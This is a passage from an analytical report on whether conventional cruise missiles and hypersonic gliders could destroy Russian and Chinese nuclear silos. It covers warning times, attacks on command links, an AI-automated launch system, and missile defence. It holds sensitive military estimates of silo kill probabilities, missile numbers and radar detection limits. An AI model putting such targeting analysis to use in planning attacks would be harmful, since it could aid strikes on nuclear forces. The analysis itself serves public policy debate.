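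An attacker needs far fewer missiles if a near miss can also destroy a silo. A Russian article from 2015 assumed that a cruise missile had to hit the lid. With a CEP of 3 metres and a lid 3 metres in radius, each missile would have a 50 per cent chance of doing so, and an attacker would need five to raise the chance above 95 per cent. In Snyder's model, the lethal area is roughly eight times the area of the lid, so one missile is enough, provided it arrives and works. He also suggests that if the lid can resist a direct hit, an attacker might do better to aim to miss it.

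### What Snyder has to assume

The most important assumption is the missiles' accuracy. The US government has said its precision-guided munitions have a CEP of less than 3 metres, but Snyder's source is an entry on guided bombs. He acknowledges that the figure is "almost certainly not the correct accuracy measurement" for cruise missiles, which compare the ground below with stored images as they approach and may miss in a different pattern. If jamming or a poor image match raised the Tomahawk's CEP to 10 metres, its kill probability against a 1,500-psi silo would fall to about 42 per cent.

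Snyder also assumes that the warhead penetrates deep enough before it explodes. He thinks it likely that the Tomahawk has a penetrating warhead similar to the JASSM's, which he calculates could reach about 7 metres even in reinforced concrete. But his calculation uses an impact speed of about 1,000 metres a second, three times the speed of sound, and a Tomahawk cruises at about 250. A dive could not make up the difference, because even without air resistance the missile would have to fall nearly 50 kilometres. Snyder notes that some Russian and Chinese anti-ship missiles cruise below the speed of sound and then accelerate to about three times that speed before impact, but he found no public figure for the American missiles. A slower warhead could still get deep enough in soft soil, but in rock or concrete his assumption about depth looks like the weakest part of his case.

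The suspension is also an unknown. A conventional shock is much shorter than a nuclear one, so the silo might not have time to reach the full speed of the ground around it. Snyder cites two older engineering models that suggest it would, and he recommends checking this with a detailed computer simulation. His estimate could also be too low. If the crucial part of the suspension is near the top of the silo, a warhead that explodes close to it might do more damage than his average implies.

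He tested a pessimistic case in which the silo reached only half the ground's peak speed, the nuclear shock it had to match was stronger, and the CEP was 4 metres. The Tomahawk's kill probability fell to 0.80 against a 1,500-psi silo and 0.59 against an American one. The JASSM's fell to 0.59 and 0.35. Conventional cruise missiles therefore still threaten silos under fairly harsh assumptions, but a single missile is no longer nearly certain to succeed.

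Even if the kill probability of 0.998 is correct, it applies only to a missile that works and reaches its target. If 85 per cent of the missiles work and 70 per cent of those get through air defences, each missile has about a 59 per cent chance of destroying its silo (0.998 × 0.85 × 0.70). Three missiles aimed at the same silo would have about a 93 per cent chance of destroying it, assuming that failures are independent.

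If there were also a 20 per cent chance that Snyder's model was wrong in some way that would make every missile fail, three missiles would have about a 75 per cent chance of destroying the silo, and adding more missiles could not raise it above 80 per cent. A chance that the defender could jam every missile of that type would limit the odds in the same way.

### Hypersonic gliders and conventional ICBMs

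A rocket accelerates a hypersonic glider to more than five times the speed of sound, after which the weapon glides and manoeuvres towards its target. In *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons*, Sanchez (2025) examined whether such gliders could destroy missiles in silos. He assumed that the glider would hit the silo's lid fast enough to damage it so badly that the missile couldn't launch. An object moving at 3 kilometres a second has about as much kinetic energy as its own weight in TNT would release, so it can do great damage without explosives.

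Sanchez found that the gliders would be about as effective against silos as nuclear ballistic missiles if they met the accuracy goals the United States has set for them. Science & Global Security's *In the Journal* (2025), the editors' summary of the volume containing his article, puts the threshold for a significant capability at a CEP of about 5 metres and calls the American goals very ambitious. If a single glider had to hit a lid 3 metres in radius, the formula above gives it only about a 22 per cent chance at a CEP of 5 metres. The chance rises to 50 per cent at 3 metres and above 99 per cent at 1 metre.

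Less accurate gliders might also work. In his 2024 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Conventional Precision-Guided Hypersonic Weapons*, Sanchez found that gliders with the accuracy already reported for hypersonic vehicles might match nuclear missiles, but only by attacking in a way that made them highly vulnerable to missile defences.

Gliders reach their targets sooner than cruise missiles, but their extra speed doesn't help a warhead penetrate the ground. Snyder puts the best impact speed for a penetrating warhead at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 metres a second. Much above that, the casing may wear away as it goes in. A glider meant to explode underground would therefore have to slow down first. Earlier American designs for intercontinental gliders also carried less than 100 kilograms of explosive. These limits are one reason to use a glider's speed against the silo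 lid instead.

*Strategy in the New Missile Age*, an article in *Security Studies*, is more reassuring, finding that American silos would probably withstand attacks by conventional intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). This doesn't directly contradict Snyder or Sanchez, who mainly considered what American cruise missiles and gliders could do to Russian and Chinese silos. American silos are smaller and harder than those, and a ballistic missile has to cross an ocean to reach them.

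The larger difference is in the assumed accuracy, which is 10 to 30 metres in the Security Studies article. If a conventional ICBM delivered a buried explosion as powerful as the Tomahawk's, its lethal radius against an American silo would be 6.95 metres by Snyder's figures. With a CEP of 10 metres, the missile would have about a 28 per cent chance of destroying the silo, and the attacker would need nine missiles for a 95 per cent chance. With a CEP of 30 metres, the chance would be under 4 per cent, and the attacker would need about 80. With a CEP of 3 metres, one missile would be enough. An analyst could therefore accept all of Snyder's physics and still agree with the article that the silos would survive, if they also accepted its accuracy range.

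It is unclear whether ICBMs will remain that inaccurate. *Emerging Accuracy of Ballistic Missile Guidance Systems* (Arthur and Kemp, 2025) simulated whole flights many times, with random errors in the instruments and in the models of gravity and the atmosphere. It found that a missile combining its own motion sensors with satellite navigation could determine its position to within a metre over intercontinental distances. The missile would need satellite coverage throughout the flight and a warhead that can steer well enough to use the information. A defender could try to block the satellite signal, but if the signal gets through, the assumption of 10 to 30 metres will look too favourable to the defender.

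### Protecting silos and using tunnels

The defender can try to slow the warhead before it hits the ground. Snyder suggests doing this with strong wires or cages above the silo, which would also leave an air gap between the explosion and the soil. Piling earth or rock on top is riskier. It absorbs some of the impact, but it can also help the warhead bury itself and direct the explosion downward. Whatever the defender builds must not block the silo's own missile at launch.

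A cage over only the lid would leave the surrounding ground exposed. For a Tomahawk attack on a 1,500-psi silo, the lethal circle is about 18 metres across and covers about 250 square metres. A cage covering that area would be large, but building it would be a small job by the standards of a missile field. An attacker could use one missile to wreck the cage and a second to attack the silo, which would at least double the number of missiles needed.

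Guns beside the silo could also shoot at an incoming missile, if the crew or its radar detected it in time. Snyder doubts that defenders can count on detecting it, since cruise missiles fly low and some are hard to pick up on radar. But he also notes that a large attack is much less likely to go unnoticed than a small one. An attacker who adds missiles to make up for failures therefore raises the risk of detection.

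New silos could be harder. In the 1980s the United States studied "superhard" silos, and a congressional staff report concluded that 26,000 psi was attainable without a very sophisticated design. The United States never built them, and reaching that hardness would have meant demolishing the existing silos or digging new ones elsewhere. China's new silos seem to be similar in size to Russia's, so they may have no extra protection.

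Deep tunnels are much safer than silos against these weapons. A warhead that digs down 7 metres can't reach a tunnel 100 metres below the surface, and the ground motion it causes fades too quickly to matter there. If the rule in the Army formulas still held 90 metres from the explosion, the ground's peak speed there would be less than a five-hundredth of what it is at 6 metres. The attacker could only collapse the entrances, and Iran reopened its collapsed entrances within weeks or months.

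### How many missiles it would take

The table uses the invented reliability and air defence values above and assumes that failures are independent. The totals cover Russia's 126 silos and China's 343, including the Chinese silos that may be empty.

| Tomahawks per silo | Chance of destroying each silo | Total for Russia | Total for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 126 | 343 |
| 2 | 83% | 252 | 686 |
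| 3 | 93% | 378 | 1,029 |
| 5 | 99% | 630 | 1,715 |

Even if the attacker fired three missiles at each silo, about eight Russian silos and 23 Chinese ones would survive on average. Attacking China's silos would also cost much more than attacking Russia's, and China can add targets by digging new silos. An attacker that couldn't tell whether a new silo was empty would have to fire several missiles at it anyway.

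The United States would have to draw these missiles from a Navy Tomahawk stock depleted by the second war against Iran. If 1,500 suitable Tomahawks remained, sending three to every Russian and Chinese silo would use 1,407 and leave 93 for bomber bases, submarine ports, command posts and air defences. Attacking only Russia's silos would leave 1,122. The United States could therefore supply an attack on Russia's silos much more easily than one on China's, provided the missiles were in the right place.

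Many conventional cruise missiles would be unsuitable or unavailable for attacking silos. The current Tomahawk has a range of 1,600 kilometres, and the two versions of the JASSM that Snyder considers have ranges of 370 and 1,000 kilometres. China built its new silo fields deep inland, so ships and aircraft would have to approach a heavily defended coast, and some aircraft would have to cross it. The missiles would also need the right warhead, and commanders would want many of them for the conventional war probably already under way. Britain, Japan, Australia and other allies have bought or ordered more Tomahawks, but each government would have to agree to join an attack on a nuclear power's arsenal.

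Russia and China have the same problem with the 400 American silos that contain missiles. At three missiles per silo, either country would need 1,200 missiles as good as the Tomahawk, all within range of the middle of North America. Snyder doubts that either has enough missiles or launch platforms now, though he expects that both eventually will. He notes that Russia had used up much of its stock of precision weapons in Ukraine, and that it was unclear how fast Russia could rebuild it.

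Destroying silos with conventional weapons depends very little on AI. The attacker already knows where the silos are, the warhead's effect depends on explosives and soil, and engineers were already writing about the Tomahawk's image matching in 1994. Battle-management software could help to plan several hundred routes around air defences and make the missiles arrive close together. That would matter because a Tomahawk takes almost two hours to fly its full range, and the defender might launch first. But software cannot make up for a shortage of missiles or make a warhead dig deeper.

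AI would also have trouble with damage assessment, where it might otherwise save the attacker many weapons. If Snyder is right about what destroys the missile, a satellite image might show a crater beside a closed lid whether or not the missile inside could still fly. The attacker therefore couldn't safely fire one Tomahawk at each silo, check the results and send more only where needed. It would have to commit two or three to every silo from the start.

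## Warning time, command links and launch before impact

Launch on warning means firing missiles after detecting an attack and before it lands, so that the attack hits empty silos. Russia's silo missiles can launch within minutes, while a Tomahawk can be in the air for almost two hours. An attacker using Tomahawks therefore has to keep the defender from detecting or recognising them until shortly before they hit. The attacker also has to hit nearly all its targets at once, because the first explosions would warn the rest of the defender's forces.

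### Flight times and the time to decide

| Weapon and path | Distance | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile at 900 km an hour | 1,600 km | 107 minutes |
| Conventional ballistic missile or glider averaging 2 km a second | 1,600 km | 13 minutes |
| Nuclear ICBM, normal path | 7,500 km | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear ICBM, flattened path | 7,500 km | 21 minutes |
| Nuclear warhead on a partial orbit | 7,500 km | 18.5 minutes |

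The first two rows are simple arithmetic. The others come from *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026), a study of weapons that enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit. The Soviet Union had such a weapon in service from 1968 until the 1980s, and China tested a similar one in 2021. Missiles on the lower paths arrive sooner but carry less. A missile could carry about 80 per cent of its normal load on the flattened path and about 45 per cent on the partial orbit, where part of the load would be the rocket that brings the warhead down.

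Conventional missiles are getting faster too. RUSI's *Conventional Prompt Strike in European Military Power* argues that attackers no longer have to trade speed against precision, so conventional ballistic missiles and gliders can threaten hardened and time-sensitive targets. But a large rocket gives off a bright plume that satellites can detect within about a minute. A cruise missile is slower, but it gives off far less heat and flies low. The attacker therefore has to choose between speed and a better chance of avoiding detection.

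Even half an hour's warning leaves leaders little time to decide. In Wright and Fetter's timeline of the US response to an ICBM attack, warning teams have to report by the fourth minute how confident they are that missiles are heading for North America. The president hears of the attack between the fourth and ninth minutes and is briefed on the options at about the tenth, when radars should confirm what the satellites detected. The president then has until about the seventeenth minute to decide, and the warheads land at about the thirtieth.

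With a partial orbit, radar confirmation would come at about 15 minutes and the warheads would arrive at 20. Leaders would have roughly 10 minutes, instead of 20, to respond or move to safety. Wright and Fetter think the United States could still launch a response in that time. They worry more about an attack with less than 10 minutes' warning, which might be possible if an enemy disguised the weapons as satellites until they began to descend.

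### What the warning systems can see

The United States watches for launches with infrared satellites, then looks for the warheads with large radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and the American mainland. Under current doctrine it can launch its silo missiles on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. Two sensors that work on different physical principles are unlikely to produce the same error at once. But a cruise missile has no large plume and flies too low for the large radars to detect, so an attack with cruise missiles alone might never meet the requirement for detection by both.

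Meeting it would not make an American launch certain. In *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) explains that Washington deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first explosions, or absorb the whole attack before replying. Hays also describes a gap in southern radar coverage, where the United States has closed radars in Texas and Georgia. Wright and Fetter note that a large south-facing radar in Florida, in service since 1969, still operates, so coverage of the southern approach is thin but not absent.

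Russia has the same two kinds of sensor. It began launching a new generation of warning satellites in 2015, after its Soviet-designed ones had failed, and has a ring of large radars around its territory. Both systems were built mainly to detect ballistic missiles. *Masters of the Air* (Plesch and Galileo, 2024) describes Russian and Chinese warning radars as "non-robust", especially against stealthy weapons, and says China's air defence network is more varied and covers more ground than Russia's.

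China started building early-warning systems later but is catching up. The US Department of Defense reports that China is working towards an "early-warning counterstrike", a Chinese term for something close to launch on warning. In 2025, the department judged that Chinese satellites could detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of its launch and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes. This warning would make it much harder to destroy the missiles in China's new silos before they launch, but it can't protect missiles whose warheads China keeps in storage.

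The Earth's curvature limits how far away a radar can detect a low-flying missile. If h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is roughly:

4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

A radar on a 30-metre mast can't detect a missile flying at 50 metres until it is about 50 kilometres away. At 900 kilometres an hour, the missile covers that distance in under three and a half minutes. A radar aircraft at 9,000 metres could detect the same missile from about 420 kilometres, 28 minutes before it arrived. Hills, stealthy shaping and echoes from the ground would shorten both distances. Warning of cruise missiles therefore requires radar aircraft in the air or a dense chain of ground radars, and Russia and China have very long borders to cover.

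### The dispute over slow weapons

Plesch and Galileo accept that most strategists consider cruise missiles too slow and too easy to detect for a disarming strike. On speed, they cite a 2009 study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The Board found "no need for one hour, global range delivery" in the scenarios it analysed, which included wars with near-peer competitors.

If a weapon takes an hour to arrive, a silo missile may already have been launched. Suppose the defender needs ten minutes to confirm an attack and decide, and two more to launch. A cruise missile covers 180 kilometres in those 12 minutes, so the defender has to detect it at least that far from its target. A ground radar next to the silo would detect it far too late, but a radar aircraft or any sensor it passed on its way inland could detect it early enough.

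Using more missiles also makes the attack harder to hide. If each of the 378 Tomahawks in the three-per-silo attack on Russia had a 1 per cent chance of being noticed in time, independently of the others, Russia would have about a 98 per cent chance of noticing at least one. If the chance per missile were only 0.1 per cent, Russia would still have about a 32 per cent chance.

But Russian crews might detect cruise missiles without recognising a disarming strike. During a conventional war, they might already be tracking dozens of missiles a day, and the ones heading for silos could look like more of the same. That would help the attacker, but the war would also have given Russia reason to disperse its mobile launchers, send submarines to sea and keep its leaders close to their communications.

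The last question is whether the defender's leaders would order a nuclear launch in response to a conventional attack. Plesch and Galileo ask whether Russia or China would risk using nuclear weapons first when the attacker had already destroyed much of their force. Russia Matters, a Harvard project, describes Russian experts who fear that Washington expects the threat of American nuclear retaliation to deter Moscow from using nuclear weapons. But Russia's published policy allows a nuclear response to a massive launch of cruise missiles across its border, and leaders who launched on warning would be deciding while they still had most of their weapons but expected to lose them.

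On balance, launch on warning is a serious obstacle to a slow strike but doesn't make one impossible. Plesch and Galileo's case is strongest for targets near a coast or border, where a missile might be in view for only a few minutes, and weakest for the large strike deep inland needed to destroy every silo.

### Where AI helps with timing

Making the missiles arrive together is a scheduling problem that software can solve well. A missile flying 400 kilometres takes 27 minutes and one flying 1,600 kilometres takes 107, so the attacker would launch the more distant missile 80 minutes earlier. If a ship is late or a storm closes a route, the software can recalculate several hundred launch times in seconds.

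The attacker could also launch more missiles at once by using more platforms. Plesch and Galileo describe Rapid Dragon, an American system that drops pallets of cruise missiles from unmodified cargo planes. US forces tested it off Norway in 2022. The system would give Russia and China a reason to treat cargo planes as possible bombers.

Arrivals would still be slightly scattered. If two-thirds of the 378 missiles arrived within 30 seconds of the planned time, with normally distributed errors, the first and last would typically land about three minutes apart. A defender who needs 12 minutes and gets no warning before the first explosion could not launch in that time, but crews who already had their orders might.

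The eight or so Russian silos that would survive such an attack are a bigger problem, because a replacement Tomahawk fired from its full range would take another 107 minutes to reach them, and AI can't make it fly faster. The attacker could keep weapons circling nearby for a second shot, but the defender might detect them, and it would still be hard to tell which silos to attack.

Software can also help the defender. A program that compared faint radar contacts from different regions could recognise one large attack, even if each contact meant little to the crew that saw it. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so give leaders more time to confer.

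In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, is more worried about AI outside the nuclear system than inside it. He points out that leaders may not know that software in an intelligence or conventional targeting system has shaped the information they see. With only minutes to decide, they would have no time to ask. He also expects this time pressure to worsen automation bias.

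Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept more autonomy in conventional systems than in nuclear ones. If so, AI could speed up the planning of a conventional attack, while the decision to retaliate would still take as long as a few people need to discuss it.

### Blinding sensors and cutting command links

An attacker might try to disable the warning system to gain time, or attack nuclear command and control to stop retaliation. Command and control consists of the people, sensors and communications that leaders use to decide on a nuclear order and send it. The attacker could jam or destroy satellites, bomb radars, break into computer networks, jam radio links or kill the leaders. Because there are far fewer command sites than launchers, attacking command and control looks easier than destroying the whole arsenal. Wright and Fetter think a state might be tempted to try it if its leaders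 believed nuclear war was coming anyway.

Satellites are a weak point in the warning system. General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, called the large American warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The United States is now adding many smaller ones in several orbits, so an attacker would have to disable far more of them. But their data may be less reliable, and Hays asks how much weight commanders should give to sensors that haven't passed the strict tests for nuclear use.

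Older analogue systems have some advantages against hackers because they offer fewer ways in. Russia Matters suggests that Russia's worries about survival may grow as Russian forces rely more on modern computer systems. The United States has the same problem as it replaces its analogue equipment with digital.

Nuclear powers have spent decades building backups against this kind of attack. American launch orders go out over several routes at once, including satellites and radio. Aircraft can take over from destroyed command centres, launch silo missiles by remote control and reach submerged submarines with very low-frequency signals from long trailing wires. Russia has Sirena-M missiles as a backup. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of cutting each of five independent routes would have only about a 59 per cent chance of cutting all five, and one working route could be enough to deliver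 the order.

Cutting off leaders from their nuclear forces doesn't always prevent a launch, either. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case all communications are lost. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines have anything similar, but US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. A country that fears losing its leaders can delegate that authority in a crisis, and an attacker may not know it has done so.

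Partial success is dangerous because the damage itself warns the defender. Suppose leaders in a severe crisis think there is a 1 per cent chance of a disarming strike in the next hour. Their satellites and several radars then fail together, which has a 50 per cent chance of happening during such a strike and a 0.1 per cent chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they are under attack is now about 83 per cent. On an ordinary day, starting from an estimate of one in 100,000, the same failure would raise it only to about 0.5 per cent. An attacker would be most likely to attempt this in a crisis, when the defender would be quickest to recognise the attack. The defender might also see a disarming strike where there is none. Galileo notes in *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* that China's conventional and nuclear missile forces share command networks, so an attack on the conventional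 forces could look like an attack on the nuclear ones.

Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar station at Armavir in May 2024 and Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons, so losing one radar evidently isn't enough to trigger a launch. But Russia had little reason to think a disarming strike had begun, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Russia might have judged the same damage very differently if the United States had caused it.

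War games suggest that some people would attack command systems if they could. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran a series of games with officers, officials and academics from around the world, and gave some groups a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that many of these groups used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could hack the system launched a nuclear attack. Players in a game don't face real consequences, so these percentages are weak evidence of what governments would do.

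### Perimeter and proposals for an American version

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Once someone had switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

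Leaders who trust a system like this to work after their deaths have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because waiting no longer risks losing the ability to retaliate. The system also makes killing the leaders much less useful to an attacker.

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving presidents too little time to respond. US Strategic Command has not adopted the idea and says that a human will stay involved in every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. US submarines at sea are hard to find, so the United States has less need of such a system than a country whose whole force might be destroyed.

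### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Handing the launch decision to a computer might make a nuclear threat more believable, because a computer wouldn't hesitate over the consequences. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the opening version, President Putin gave NATO a vague warning against using missiles or strike aircraft, then threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if it did. Some participants read that he had given the order to his military in the usual way, and others that an AI system would launch automatically. The members of parliament read both accounts, in random order.

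The table shows the effect of automation compared with the same explicit threat under human control.

| Participants | Was nuclear use more likely if NATO intervened? | Were people readier to back down? | Was accidental use more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by about 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No clear difference | Yes |
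| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points | No clear difference |

In the first experiment, participants read that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. The researchers removed that sentence from the later experiments because a real system might include an override. Removing it made the test harder. The MPs' answers are the most relevant and the most puzzling. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated, but were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

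Explicit threats also changed people's views, with or without automation. In the first experiment, 35 per cent of people thought nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

These results are only indirect evidence about a disarming strike. In the experiments, Putin's threat was meant to protect an invasion, and people had good reason to doubt that he would start a nuclear war over it. A threat to retaliate after losing most of one's arsenal is much easier to believe. An attacker would instead doubt whether the surviving forces would receive the order, which the experiments didn't test.

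Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a real government would be very unlikely to share the computer code that could prove its claim, and would have a reason to bluff. They think a claim could still work if the other side considered it reasonably likely to be true.

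### The price of false alarms

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and didn't pass the warning to his superiors. The Soviet Union also had a computer program, VRYAN, that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it mainly information that fitted their fears, and Schwartz and Horowitz write that this bias contributed to a Soviet alert during a NATO exercise in 1983. A modern AI system would have a related problem, because there is hardly any real data on nuclear attacks to train it on.

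Even a very reliable system would be dangerous if it could launch missiles without human approval. Suppose it has a one in 10,000 chance each day of mistaking something for an attack. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 52 per cent, and any false alarm would start a nuclear war. If the system needed two independent signs of attack, each with the same daily error rate, the 20-year risk would fall below one in 10,000. But the signs might not be independent in a crisis, when a cyberattack could produce both falsely.

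The risks of automating launch on warning would therefore outweigh the benefits for a country whose submarines or mobile launchers are likely to survive an attack. Perimeter's design was safer because it required both nuclear explosions and a broken link to the leadership, and then left the launch decision to a person. But if Perimeter still works as it did in the Cold War, a purely conventional attack might never trigger it, because there would be no nuclear explosions to detect.

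## Missile defence against the missiles that survive

If a first strike leaves the enemy with 60 warheads, it has failed unless missile defences can stop nearly all of them in flight. Interceptors that would make almost no difference against a whole arsenal could matter much more against so few warheads, especially if the surviving crews launched at different times as orders reached them.

### Why a weak defence can matter

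Suppose the enemy launches its 60 surviving warheads. The attacker fires two interceptors at each, and each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target. A warhead gets through only if both miss, so the expected number of hits is:

60 × 0.3² = 5.4

This uses 120 interceptors. Leakage, the share of warheads that get through, is 9 per cent. If the enemy launched 1,500 warheads instead, the 120 interceptors could stop at most 120 of them, so leakage would be at least 92 per cent.

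The chance of stopping all 60 warheads is about 0.3 per cent. Firing four interceptors at each would raise it to about 61 per cent, but would take 240 interceptors.

All of this assumes that interceptors fail independently. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) points out that extra shots don't help if interceptors miss because they share a design flaw or can't pick out the warhead. If there were a 20 per cent chance of a flaw that made every interceptor miss, the expected number of hits would rise from 5.4 to 16.3, and adding interceptors could never bring it below 12.

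### Boost, midcourse and terminal defence

A defence can attack an intercontinental missile in three phases of its flight. The times below come from the American Physical Society and are for missiles flying from North Korea to the United States.

| Phase | Duration | What the defence has to detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 3–5 minutes | The bright exhaust of a rising missile | Few interceptors are close enough |
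| Midcourse | 20–30 minutes | A warhead about a metre long, among debris and decoys | Interceptors may attack the wrong objects |
| Terminal | Under a minute | A warhead falling through the atmosphere | Each site protects only a small area |

In the boost phase, a missile is easy to detect and still carries all its warheads and decoys, so one hit can stop them all. But an interceptor has to start within a few hundred kilometres of the missile, so ships and ground launchers can't reach missiles rising from deep inside Russia or China. CBO's *Costs of Implementing Recommendations of the 2019 Missile Defense Review* notes that aircraft carrying interceptors would have to fly close to the launching country's airspace or inside it. The remaining option is to put interceptors on satellites.

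Interceptors in low orbit can't stay over one place, so most of them are out of range at any moment. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) calculated how many a defence would need in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*. An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the burn time the missile has left after the defence has detected the launch, assessed it and released the interceptor.

If a Chinese silo missile burns for 190 seconds and the defence takes 30 seconds to release an interceptor that flies at 4 kilometres a second, the interceptor can travel 640 kilometres before the burn ends. Adding 25 kilometres for the radius of the silo field gives a circle of about 1.4 million square kilometres within which a satellite is in reach. The satellites pass over a band of the Earth of about 345 million square kilometres, so the defence needs about 248 in orbit for every one within reach. To have one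 shot at each of 110 missiles launched together from China's densest silo field, it would need about 27,300 satellites. Starlink, the largest satellite network, has about 10,500.

The number of interceptors needed falls in proportion to the number of missiles. If a first strike had destroyed 100 of the 110 missiles, about 2,500 interceptors would be enough for one shot at each of the remaining ten. A constellation far too small to stop a full Chinese attack could therefore be useful after a first strike. But its satellites would go no farther north than about 42 degrees, so it couldn't stop missiles launched from a Russian submarine in the Barents Sea, at more than 70 degrees north.

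The enemy can also build missiles that burn faster. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile with a burn time of 100 seconds would be only 5 per cent heavier. By the same formula, the defence would need about 130,000 interceptors to counter 110 such missiles, or nearly 12,000 to counter ten. Even a successful boost-phase hit may leave the warhead intact, and the warhead could fall short of its target and explode in another country.

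Midcourse defence has far more time, but it has to tell warheads from the objects around them. Space has no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The enemy can release metal-coated balloons that look like warheads to radar and infrared sensors, or hide the warhead in a balloon too. It can also break up the missile's last stage to produce debris about as visible to radar as the warhead.

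A first strike reduces the number of missiles but doesn't remove the decoys from those that survive. If each of the 60 warheads travels with nine convincing decoys, the defence has 600 possible targets and 120 interceptors. On average it aims at 12 of the warheads and destroys about eight, so about 52 get through, compared with 5.4 without decoys.

The retaliating country could also use one or two warheads to blind the defence. According to the American Physical Society, a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create an electrically charged region more than 400 kilometres across. The early-warning radars that the American system relies on couldn't track objects in or behind it.

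In the terminal phase, the atmosphere slows light decoys more than warheads, which helps the defender tell them apart. By then the warhead is less than a minute from its target, so interceptors have to be close to what they protect. An enemy with five warheads left can aim them at cities that have no interceptors nearby.

### American interceptors and their tests

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the only system deployed to protect the continental United States from intercontinental missiles. It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. Each carries a kill vehicle, a small craft that destroys a warhead by steering into it. If each of the 44 were fired at a different one of the 60 warheads, with the same 0.7 chance of success, about 29 warheads would get through.

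A success rate of 0.7 is generous, since GMD has hit its target in only a little over half of its roughly 20 intercept tests since 1999. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, credits the system in *Missile Defense System (MDS)* with the ability to stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. But the American Physical Society considers the system's capabilities low even against North Korea, and expects them to stay low for 15 years.

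The tests can't settle this disagreement. The test office complains that the Missile Defense Agency, which develops these systems, often designs flight tests to demonstrate one new feature rather than to reproduce a real attack. The tests have used too few kinds of countermeasure and too few missiles at once. In 2024 the agency also stopped funding a digital simulation of the whole system, and the office thinks nobody can fully assess the system without one.

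The United States has a second possible midcourse interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIA, which it developed with Japan to stop shorter-range missiles. In November 2020 the destroyer *John Finn* used one to destroy a target that imitated an intercontinental missile. The target flew from Kwajalein Atoll towards waters north-east of Hawaii, and the ship fired using tracking data from other sensors. The test showed that the interceptor can hit a target of that speed, but it is much weaker evidence of reliability, because an interceptor that worked only half the time would have an even chance of passing a single test.

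Israel's success in stopping rockets and missiles is weak evidence too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* cites a claimed success rate of 80 to 90 per cent for Iron Dome, the Israeli system for short-range rockets. Those rockets are much slower than intercontinental warheads and don't release decoys in space. Stopping 90 per cent of conventional rockets also saves many lives, but the same success rate against 60 nuclear warheads would still let six through.

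The recent wars with Iran have used up interceptors that a layered defence of the United States would need. CNN reported that US forces fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors in the 12-day war of June 2025, about a quarter of their stock. THAAD is an army system that stops shorter-range missiles near the end of their flight, and the Pentagon has considered upgrading it to stop intercontinental ones. Iran's missile attacks on US forces in the longer war of 2026 must have reduced the stocks further. Interceptors are expensive to replace, and an SM-3 Block IIA interceptor now costs almost $30 million.

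These wars did not use up the 44 GMD interceptors. The shortage is in the layers meant to intercept missiles that GMD misses. It would probably be worst after weeks of conventional war, when a disarming strike was most likely.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

Golden Dome is President Trump's plan for a missile shield over the whole United States. His executive order of January 2025 called for defences, including interceptors in orbit, against missiles of every kind from any enemy. According to PBS News (2026), he expected the shield to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029.

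The Pentagon's schedule is slower. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described two stages in September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to protect against a surprise attack on US leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". The second, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

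Most of the design is secret, so the Congressional Budget Office, or CBO, worked out its own version from the executive order. It estimated a cost of $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* lists the layers:

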